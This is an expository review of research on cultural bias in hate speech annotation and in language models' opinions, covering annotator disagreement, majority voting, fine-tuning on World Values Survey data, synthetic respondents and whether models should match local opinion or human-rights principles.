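In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) avoided uneven groups by having five people from each of five countries label every post. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts labelled by 1,061 people from Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Africa. They took 980 posts from an older dataset with mostly American sources. For the remaining 600, they asked people in the other four countries which groups were often insulted there and with what words, then searched for those words on Reddit and YouTube. A similar search in India might well have turned up "presstitute".

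Each country's label was the majority vote of its five annotators. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, so as a baseline, Lee and colleagues also drew groups of five at random, ignoring country. Two random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while two countries agreed on 78.8% on average. The gap was therefore only about two percentage points on average, though it was seven for Singapore and South Africa. The effect is too large to be chance, but most of the disagreement between countries would also appear between any two small groups. Some of Singapore's difference may also come from recruiting its annotators through a different platform.

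Countries agreed more often on the older, mostly American posts (80.5%) than on the new local ones (76.2%). Understanding some posts requires knowledge that outsiders lack. A racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black district of New York, counted as hate in every country except South Africa.

GPT-4's labels matched the American ones for 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean ones for 74.7%. The gap remained for posts on which all of a country's annotators agreed (95.3% and 87.1%), so disagreement among Singaporeans doesn't fully explain it. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful in Singapore did not help.

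### Offensiveness in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues covered far more countries with D3CODE, in which 4,309 people rated how offensive English comments were. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and a group of Asian countries that includes China and Japan (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

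Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and they did not always split into the West and everywhere else. Most annotators in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries chose "offensive" for one comment attacking transgender athletes, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, India and the Asian group did not.

The annotators also completed the questionnaire on six kinds of moral concern that Zewail and colleagues later used to test models. Those who cared more about protecting others from harm, or about purity, tended to rate comments as more offensive, and these two concerns explained part of the difference between regions. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Xu and Jurgens cite this research as evidence that moral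 values influence these judgements more than geography or culture does.

That summary is a little too strong. The 39.5% includes everything that distinguishes one person from another, such as mood, age, how they use the scale, and how well they read English. Moral values alone had a modest effect. Someone who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. By comparison, the gap between the Arab countries and Oceania was 0.39 points. Davani and colleagues also sorted the annotators into six groups with similar moral values and found that regional groups were generally more distinct in their ratings than these moral groups. It is safer to conclude that people within a country differ far more than countries do, and that moral values explain some of this.

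Davani and colleagues compared the ratings in D3CODE with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores matched the ratings of Latin American and Arab annotators best, and those of annotators from Oceania and the Asian group worst. One possible reason is that companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. A dataset's builders and annotators can come from different places, so knowing where one group lives isn't enough to tell whose judgement the labels reflect.

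### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that a fifth of a country's people always find a certain word insulting and everyone else never does. A team collects 1,000 comments containing the word and shows each to five people chosen at random. About 20% of the individual answers will be "insulting". But the team keeps only the majority's answer, so a comment gets that label only if at least three of its five annotators belong to the fifth who object. The probability is

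P = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Only about 58 of the 1,000 comments will be labeled "insulting", and those labels will look like mistakes. Hiring more annotators makes the problem worse. With 25 people per comment, the chance that a comment gets the label falls below 0.1%, so probably none will. A model trained on these labels would learn that the word is harmless, although one in five people object to it every time.

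Teams merge labels this way because they assume that each text has one correct label and that disagreement is mostly error. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this confuses the statistical meaning of "bias", giving answers far from the average, with the ordinary meaning, being prejudiced. If four annotators don't recognise a slur and the fifth belongs to the group it targets, the fifth's answer will be far from the average, but that person may be the only one who understood the comment.

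Some researchers have responded to this criticism by developing perspectivism, the practice of keeping each annotator's label and treating disagreement as information. But someone who clicks at random also disagrees with the others, so teams that no longer treat agreement as a sign of quality need another way to detect carelessness. Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's task and removed anyone who got one wrong. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but they can't show whether an unusual answer to a hard question was sincere.

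### Whether to ask for the annotator's own view

Dataset builders also decide how much the annotator's opinion should count. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which annotators are encouraged to give their own view, from prescriptive ones, under which they must apply a view someone else has written down.

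They demonstrated the difference with 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators in three groups of 20. The first group read only the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second received detailed guidelines and had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but received only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement between two annotators | Kappa |
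|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement. People given only a definition seem to have relied on their own opinions. Similarly, when Davani and colleagues gave half of their annotators a definition of extremely offensive language, the differences between regions narrowed but did not disappear.

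Each kind of guideline suits a different purpose. A social media company has to apply one policy to everyone, so it needs labels that follow the policy. Detailed guidelines also make the imposed view public, so people can object to it. A researcher who wants to know what Nigerians find hateful needs Nigerian annotators to give their own views, because a kappa of 0.78 shows only that 20 people followed the same instructions. If a team in California wrote those instructions, annotators in Lagos would consistently reproduce the team's judgements, and the dataset would wrongly appear to be a reliable record of African views.

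Descriptive guidelines also have a weakness, because the answers represent only the people who gave them. Röttger and colleagues note that a representative spread of opinion on each text could require dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and most datasets have far fewer. They are most critical of teams that never choose between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines, because the resulting labels are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent policy, and users can't tell what a disagreement between annotators means.

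People also answer differently when they think about the consequences, so even an apparently factual label can depend on what annotators believe it is for. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned.

### Do groups predict individuals?

Recruiting a wider range of people will change a dataset only if group membership affects the labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict an individual's judgements. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

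The study used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Its basic model learned from each annotator's own labels. A second version also grouped annotators by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third assigned them to groups at random. On a standard measure of accuracy, the scores for men were 68.0 with no groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, they were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. The differences between the versions were not significant for any of the four characteristics.

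The result is a good reason not to treat one Indonesian annotator as representative of Indonesia, but it is weaker evidence on whether recruiting Indonesians is useful. All 5,002 annotators lived in the United States, so the experiment couldn't test whether an annotator's country matters. The models had also already seen about 20 labels from each person. If someone's past answers show that they object to swearing, knowing their age adds little, even if age helped shape their view. Orlikowski and colleagues write that their results don't refute the usefulness of demographic information.

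CREHate and D3CODE fit this pattern, with small differences between groups and large ones within them. Small differences can still matter when a filter screens millions of comments, and a dataset can't show them if everyone who labelled it came from one country.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between annotators may come from their own inconsistency rather than from different perspectives. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 Americans label 200 short texts and then label them again two weeks later. Annotators repeated their own earlier answer 74.2% of the time, while two different annotators agreed 66.7% of the time.

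This objection is stronger than it first appears, because a perspectivist who kept every label would also keep a lot of noise. When asked whether a text was offensive, people agreed with their own earlier answers 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. Two people with identical views who each wavered this much would also agree about 74.4% of the time, so real differences between people would account for only about six of the 32 percentage points of disagreement.

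The figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. A related experiment suggests that combining labels from several people would help, because individual inconsistencies partly cancel out. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked German speakers to label 96 hate speech examples twice. The 22 who passed the attention checks repeated their own answers 74.5% of the time, but the majority's answer stayed the same for 88.4% of the examples.

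That is an argument for combining labels within each group, not across all of them. A team can publish the individual labels and also report each group's answer separately, as Lee and colleagues did with countries. Wavering also can't explain their result for Singapore and South Africa, since the random groups they used for comparison contained people who wavered just as much.

### Every corrective dataset has builders too

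A team that replaces American labels with Indonesian ones still chooses which Indonesians to ask, what to ask them about, and which of the country's languages to use. D3CODE was meant to correct a Western bias, but its comments came from existing English datasets. Davani and colleagues analysed age, gender and social status but not caste, because they wanted categories that people recognise everywhere. That choice may have hidden one of the most important differences among Indian annotators. A critic might say that if every dataset has a standpoint, a new one only exchanges one bias for another.

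A dataset can suit one purpose better than another without being neutral. Singaporean labels are a better basis than American ones for a filter that Singaporeans will use, even though those labels don't represent every Singaporean. Santy and colleagues argue that language technology can be inclusive even if not every tool works for everyone, and they value datasets made deliberately for one language or community. Having several datasets also helps expose the assumptions in each. The American slant of older hate speech data became much easier to measure once Lee and colleagues had Singaporean labels for the same posts.

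Some researchers disclose their standpoint in a positionality statement. Santy and colleagues write in theirs that they all live in the United States, come from Belgium, France, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States, and know about the harm done by biased datasets mostly from research rather than experience. They add that their approach assumes positionality can be measured.

The last admission is the most useful because readers can connect it to a specific choice, representing a standpoint by a correlation. The list of nationalities is harder to use, because if demographic groups predict individual labels poorly, a researcher's nationality is a poor guide to how they designed a study. Such statements can also put researchers at the same risk as annotators who disclose their religion or sexuality.

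A data statement records where a dataset's texts came from, which variety of a language they use, who the annotators were and what instructions they received. Röttger and colleagues published one for their experiment, along with the full guidelines and every label. Readers can check these details against the data and compare the labels of different annotators, which they can't do with a statement of the researchers' identity.

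Data statements are useful only if they include what later users need. The public version of Social Chemistry has no information about individual annotators, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* had to request the annotators' gender, age and income from the dataset's makers. Documentation also can't supply judgements that nobody collected. A developer in Jakarta who reads that Social Chemistry covers North American norms will know to look for another dataset but may not find one.

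## Do new data and further training correct the lean?

A country prompt changes a model's answers only while the prompt is in use. To change its default answers, developers have to train the model further on examples of the opinions they want it to learn. Survey answers are the obvious place to start because they are the most plentiful.

### Training on survey answers

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested whether a little survey data could fix a model's worst errors. They sorted World Values Survey respondents from the United States, China and Slovakia into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which wave 7 does not cover. They had three models answer 100 times as a member of each group, rating how important God is in their life from 1 to 10. They compared these answers with the real ones using the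 Wasserstein distance, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap.

For two of the models, the Polish Bielik-11B and the smaller Chinese Qwen3-4B, the researchers picked the five groups that each model matched worst. They fine-tuned each model on its five groups' most common answers to at least 200 other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion so the model couldn't improve on the question about God by memorising the answer. Training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

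The five groups whose answers Bielik matched worst were all American. Among men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for example, 37% chose 10, while Bielik chose 5 about 90% of the time. After training, the distance between Bielik's answers and the group's fell for all five groups, by an average of 16.8%.

But the distance grew for other groups. Bielik's average distance fell from 0.249 to 0.217 for the Slovak groups but rose from 0.173 to 0.250 for the Chinese ones. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, it more than tripled. After training, the five groups Bielik matched worst were all older Chinese people, and its average distance over all 63 groups rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245. Qwen did even worse. The five groups it matched worst were Chinese, and training on their answers increased the distance for four of them.

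The researchers conclude that Bielik learned something about Americans that carried over from other topics to religion. A simpler explanation is that it learned to choose higher numbers for everyone. That would bring it closer to Americans and Slovaks, many of whom say God is very important to them, and further from Chinese people, 52% of whom chose 1. The researchers describe Bielik's change as a general upward shift. Qwen's answers for elderly Chinese men also moved up in the example they plot.

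The experiment used one test question, and it doesn't directly test the Western lean, since Bielik matched Americans worst. Still, it is a good reason to check every country after training a model for one of them. The average change for the 58 groups outside the training data was too small to be statistically significant, so it didn't show the damage to the Chinese groups.

### The values or the questionnaire?

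A model trained and tested on the same survey may learn which answers are popular without learning who gives them. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) looked for this in six small models, which they trained on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Bolivia and the United States. They then tested the models on 80 other people per country, using the same 31 questions.

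Training brought every model closer to people's real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But it also made the models' answers much more alike across countries. On a scale where 0 means people from different countries always give the same answer, the real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers for Nigerians as for New Zealanders.

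The scoring method gives partial credit for near misses, which helps explain how a model can improve while ignoring where people live. Suppose a third of people answer 1 on a five-point question, a third answer 3 and a third answer 5. A model that answers 3 for everyone scores 67 out of 100, while one that gives the three answers in the right proportions but assigns them to people at random scores only 56.

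The human figure of 37.9 is too high a target because it includes ordinary disagreement between individuals, even neighbours. A model that perfectly reproduced each country's typical answers would score lower, but that doesn't explain a score of 0.5. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data didn't prevent the problem, so the models weren't just copying Western respondents.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) set a harder test by using different questions for training and testing. Models had to predict each respondent's answers from a description of about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei trained one model, a version of Tülu 3, on 100,000 answers that people in 12 countries gave to 15 questions. Its accuracy on six new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%.

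Some of that improvement probably reflects general knowledge about people's values. But choosing the most common answer to each question, regardless of the respondent, would be right 52.6% of the time. Choosing the most common answer in the respondent's country would be right 63.2% of the time, although this method unfairly uses the test answers. The trained model, which was given a paragraph about each person, scored between the two.

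Its predictions also varied much less than people's answers do. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the answers. Survey training lowered the average ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was 0.87 for the United Kingdom and 0.70 for the Netherlands, but 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. Earlier fine-tuning had already created a gap between Western and other countries, and training on the survey data widened it.

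Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because a model that makes its best guess for each person will give the same answer for people with similar descriptions, even though they may disagree. Ziaei estimates that ideal guesses based on these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread in answers on average. The model's answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that, so it wasn't using all the information in the descriptions.

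An earlier project, CultureLLM, is better evidence that survey training can teach something beyond the questionnaire. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, its developers trained a separate add-on for each culture on World Values Survey questions and reworded versions of them. The models then got better at detecting offensive language, a task that isn't in the survey. Separate add-ons may also avoid the problem with Bielik, because a correction for one country doesn't have to apply to the others. But detecting offensive language is very different from advising someone on a marriage, and neither Ziaei nor Czolgowski and Iyasele tested advice.

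### When the replies are too alike

Preference data can show only which of the offered replies people liked best. If a grieving person wants a reply that draws on their faith, but all four replies on the screen are secular, their choice can't reveal that.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose between replies that reflected different values, mostly those on the cultural map, such as traditional versus secular-rational. They also gave the requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the replies.

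People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' replies hardly varied. Nearly all their English replies leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The survey also found that, on these everyday requests, the cultural map's two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. Most of the disagreement was among people in the same country, so a model with a Western lean fails many Americans as well as many Indians.

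Developers usually collect several replies by running a model repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. These replies differ in wording but mostly express the same values. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional one. Asking a model to write all four replies at once and make them "represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%. This method is called negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

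To test whether this helps a model learn, the researchers took the requests from PRISM, the preference dataset with participants from 75 countries, and prepared three sets of replies. GPT-4o picked the reply in each set that best fitted a given value, and they trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the larger Llama model's replies fitted the value better after one common kind of preference training than before. A result of 50% means no change.

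| Value | One model, run repeatedly | 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Using 21 models barely helped, because their replies were so similar. Using one model with better instructions helped far more. But GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies make a preference easier to learn, not that training on human choices would correct the lean. The researchers leave that question to later work.

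They collected the human choices in a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Hindi or Portuguese. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 requests, so users of the dataset can see how much people disagree about the same replies. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

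Even at that price, the researchers struggled to recruit a cross-section of each country. Annotators had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English, so they all needed to know some. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and about 82% had completed a degree or other post-secondary course. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers published a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

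Community Alignment is a large improvement for Hindi and Portuguese. But three of its five countries are Western, and none is in Africa or the Middle East, where models tend to match opinion worst. The replies also came from a Llama model, so people could choose only between the model's versions of traditional and secular advice. A devout Hindu might find the "traditional" reply no more familiar than the others.

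### Learning from disagreement

The simplest way to predict each annotator's labels is to train a separate model for each annotator. Training one model with a separate output for each annotator takes less compute. The shared part of the model, which processes the text, learns the language from everyone's labels, while each output learns one person's judgements.

Both methods work badly for annotators who labelled only a few texts. In a set of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the 11 annotators labelled 7,982 tweets and another only 676. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) deal with this by grouping annotators who tend to agree, based on how often each pair gave the same label to the same texts, corrected for chance agreement. The model then predicts one label per group. The 11 annotators of the Pidgin tweets formed three groups.

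The study used 40 datasets in 18 languages, nearly all spoken in Africa, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Yorùbá. The labels record whether a text is positive or negative, which emotions it expresses, or whether it is hateful. These datasets show that labels from individual annotators are less scarce in African languages than the inventory by Xu and Jurgens suggests. But they identify annotators only by an anonymous number, so nobody can tell whether a group of annotators consists of, say, older people or Muslims.

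Grouping annotators made sense for only 15 of the datasets, because in the rest each annotator already counted as a group. On all 15, a model with one output per group beat one trained on majority labels, by a median of 6.4 points out of 100. On 11 of them, it also beat a model with one output per annotator. The group model takes less computing than training a separate model for each person, which for the Pidgin tweets would mean 11 models of 2.24 gigabytes each.

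The three largest gains, of 26 to 39 points, are misleading. The study's measure, F1, combines the share of a label's uses that are correct (precision) with the share of its true cases that the model finds (recall), and averages the result over all the labels. In the Pidgin data, 55% of tweets are negative. A model that calls every tweet negative gets

F1 = 2 × 0.55 × 1 / (0.55 + 1) ≈ 0.71

for that label and 0 for the other two, an average of about 0.24. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.235. It had apparently learned to give every tweet the same label, so almost anything would have beaten it. The same is true of the Mozambican Portuguese tweets and the English hate speech data.

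Belay and colleagues' measure of success is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to preserve minority views. They merged the groups' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with the annotators' majority label. The study is therefore evidence that keeping disagreement during training helps a model predict the majority label, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts the smaller groups' labels well. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that similar methods make their largest errors for people who often disagree with others.

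### Filling the gaps with imaginary people

Some researchers propose having models generate the missing opinions. A developer without survey data for a country could describe a few thousand imaginary residents to a model, have it answer survey questions as each of them, and use the results to measure opinion or to train another model. These synthetic respondents cost almost nothing and never refuse to answer.

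The idea has had some success in the United States. Ziaei cites a project that fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments, which brought their predictions for new studies 26% closer to people's real answers. In another project, models given transcripts of two-hour interviews reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

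The argument becomes circular where a model is wrong about the population. Its synthetic answers come from what it has already learned, so they contain the same errors, and a second model trained on them will learn those errors as if they were new evidence. Only a survey of real people could reveal the problem, and a developer who had that survey wouldn't need the synthetic one.

One of Ziaei's test questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained Tülu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and so did GPT-4o without any survey training. In Kenya, the real average was 3.44, and answers varied widely. A charity that relied on the synthetic Kenyan answers would conclude that the country did not need a campaign against domestic violence. An assistant should condemn such violence when it gives advice, but that makes it a poor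 source on how many people think the violence can be justified.

Simple fixes recovered only part of the variety. Making the trained model's choice of words more random changed just 3.7% of its answers. When Ziaei sent 5% of the questions to an untrained model instead, the spread of answers for Nigerians rose from 13% to 36% of the real spread. But the untrained model was right only 39% of the time, so some of the added variety was error. Asking GPT-4o for percentages and drawing answers from them restored the spread on the question about wife-beating, but made its individual predictions less accurate.

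The method is also least reliable in the countries where developers need it most. Liu and colleagues found that models matched only a few countries well, and the worst matches included Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Those errors were found only because interviewers had surveyed people there. Without such a survey, nobody would know how large a country's errors were.

Ziaei describes a method that uses a limited number of real answers to correct synthetic estimates. Without the correction, the estimates were off by between 24% and 86%. The interview transcripts also add information that the model didn't have. But both approaches require talking to people in the country, an expense the developer was hoping to avoid.

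## Should a model's opinions match those of its users' country?

Most studies of the Western lean measure how far a model's answers are from each country's average opinion and treat a smaller distance as better. This assumes that a model should share its users' opinions, but few of the studies argue for that. Durmus and colleagues avoid the assumption. They wrote that they wanted to learn whose views a model over- or under-represents, and that they made no "definitive claims about ideal levels of cultural representation".

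A developer could have a model match local opinion, present the range of opinion, withhold an opinion, or follow the same stated principles everywhere. There is a reasonable case for each.

### One question, four replies

Suppose someone in Turkey asks a chatbot whether there is anything wrong with being gay. Most people there would probably say yes, judging by Turkish answers to the World Values Survey. The person asking could be a father whose son has just come out, or the son himself. Whatever the developer's aim, the model can truthfully report that most Turks disapprove, but what it should add depends on that aim.

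A model that matched local opinion would agree with the majority. The best argument for matching it is that a few foreign companies make most of the models, and Turks never chose those companies' values. Governments also want models that fit their countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes locally relevant AI as including "reflecting cultural norms and values". Advice also has to work where the user lives, because a son who follows advice meant for Amsterdam could lose his home. But a model can warn him of that risk without agreeing with the people who would throw him out.

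It is also unclear what matching a country's opinions would mean in a single conversation. If 80% of a country's people disapprove of homosexuality, a model that reproduced that split would condemn gay people in about four out of five conversations and accept them in the rest, at random. A model that always sided with the majority would be more consistent, but it would ignore the other 20% and score worse on the usual similarity measures.

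To present the range of opinion, the model could explain the religious objections, the medical view that homosexuality is not an illness, and the arguments of Turks who support equal rights. The father and the son could then judge for themselves, and the son would learn that some of his compatriots are on his side. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this aim Overton pluralism. (The Overton window is the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate.)

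Someone still has to choose which views a model presents. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines the aim as generating all "reasonable" perspectives, but people who disagree about homosexuality also disagree about which views of it are reasonable. Researchers have seldom tested this aim. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works with both a clear aim and real human opinions for comparison. Only four of them tested whether models cover the range of opinion, and none of those four looked at countries separately. Ten tested whether models match the shares of opinion in particular countries or regions.

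A model that withheld its opinion might explain the law and suggest a counsellor, but decline to judge. Developers have good reason to want this, because their models talk to people on every side of most moral disputes. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same reasoning counts against giving a model opinions on sexuality.

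It is hard for a model to stay neutral. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that an AI system doesn't make moral judgements. Anyone who thinks such sex is always wrong would see that choice as a judgement. The son might also take a refusal to answer as disapproval, especially if the model readily answers that there is nothing wrong with being left-handed.

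A model that followed stated principles would tell both father and son that there is nothing wrong with being gay, perhaps more gently to the father. The son would get the same answer in Ankara as in Amsterdam. Anyone can also read the principles and object to them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, forbids content that demeans people for their sexual orientation. In one of its examples, the model agrees to write a paragraph against "conversion therapy" and adds that the criticism isn't aimed at any religion.

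The drawback is that a company in California then decides the matter for Turkey. OpenAI allows a model's language or tone to be adapted to a country, but not "the substance or balance of facts". That rule doesn't cover the father's question, because whether homosexuality is wrong isn't a question of fact.

### Do less Western models conflict more with human rights?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic refer to human rights in their principles, so a model that matched local opinion everywhere might often violate those principles. Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence of this in five models, including BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. They asked each model questions from the World Values Survey and ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's. They then correlated each ranking with the five WEIRD qualities. A correlation of 0 would mean the model was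 no closer to Western countries than to others.

Three of the models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, also assessed every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a conflict if at least two of the three classified it as violating an article.

| Model | Correlation with being Western | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
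|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. This holds only against GPT-4. GPT-3.5 has the highest correlation with being Western, yet it did worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters and only slightly better than Qwen on the Universal Declaration. Llama-3 leans more Western than Qwen and did worse on all four documents. The table mainly shows that GPT-4 gave fewer conflicting answers than the other models, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it more thoroughly to avoid harmful answers.

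The judging was also too rough to detect small differences. When the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, they found that the judges had got about 9% wrong, which is more than most of the gaps in the table. The judges also assessed their own answers. Some of the conflicts they found weren't real. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections". The judges counted that as a violation of political rights, even though the answer only reported an abuse and didn't approve of it.

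Individual questions are better evidence that local opinion and human rights can conflict. GPT-3.5 and Qwen agreed that men, not women, should earn the family's money, an opinion much more common in Zimbabwe than in Australia. In New Zealand, 91% of people say that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajik opinion would tell a Tajik woman that her husband may sometimes be justified in beating her. Presumably few critics of the Western lean want that, so matching local opinion can't be the right aim for every question.

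### Are human rights Western?

One objection is that human rights are themselves a Western standard. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, when most of Africa was still under colonial rule, and it has much more about individual freedoms than about duties to family or community. On this view, a model that applied the declaration everywhere would lean Western by design.

Zhou and colleagues point out that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the declaration too. Of the 58 countries then in the United Nations, 48 voted for it and none voted against. African, Arab and Southeast Asian governments later agreed on documents of their own. The African one gives more weight to collective rights, and the other two to state sovereignty and local values, but all three affirm equality and human dignity. But governments wrote these documents, and their people may not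 share the views in them.

The answer works better for women's employment than for homosexuality. All four documents include a right to work and prohibit discrimination against women, so a model that tells a woman in Cairo she may take a job can appeal to a principle her own government has endorsed. None of the four mentions sexual orientation. OpenAI's rule against demeaning gay people therefore relies on an interpretation of equality that many governments reject.

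Where a principle comes from also doesn't settle whether it is right. The people who appeal to these rights against local opinion are often local themselves, like the Turks who campaign for gay rights over their neighbours' objections.

### How much does a person's country explain?

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested how well a person's country predicts whether models' answers match that person's. The researchers, at Ghent University, used answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the 2023 and 2024 European Social Survey. They put 47 of the survey's questions, on subjects such as trust, climate change and gay rights, to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and kept its most common answer.

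They then gave every person a score for each model. On a question with R possible answers, where the person chose a and the model chose b, the score is

A = 1 − |a − b| / R

A person whose answer is two steps from the model's on a five-point question scores 0.6 on that question. The person's overall score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered.

Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in these scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For each model, at least 72% of the variation was therefore among people in the same country.

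Country still explained about as much of the variation as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Reweighting the data so that every country had a similar mix of people hardly changed the gaps between countries. But country and all 15 characteristics together left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

Some of what remains is probably inconsistency in how people answer surveys. The study also covers mostly European countries, and country would probably explain more in a sample that included Nigeria and Indonesia. The choice of questions matters too, since country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about abstract personal values.

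Models were generally closer to people who were richer, better educated and less religious. Muslims had the lowest average score of any group, 0.051 below Protestants, which is more than half the gap between Sweden (the closest country) and Bulgaria (the furthest). Wightman and colleagues suggest that the questions on gay rights and gender equality may partly explain this, because most models either refused to answer them or supported equality. Developers already seem to use a mix of two approaches, having models withhold opinions and having them stick to principles.

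### Minorities within a country

A model can match a country's average perfectly and still be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. If a model reverses the two groups, the national share it predicts is still exactly right:

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5

Its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points, but a researcher who compared only national averages would find no error.

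Matching a country's average view would also overlook the people who most need a second opinion. A gay teenager in a disapproving town may have nobody else to ask, and a model that matched local opinion would repeat what everyone around him already thinks. But concern for minorities doesn't always favour the liberal answer, because the same argument applies to a devout Muslim in Sweden, for whom the average Swedish answer would be too secular.

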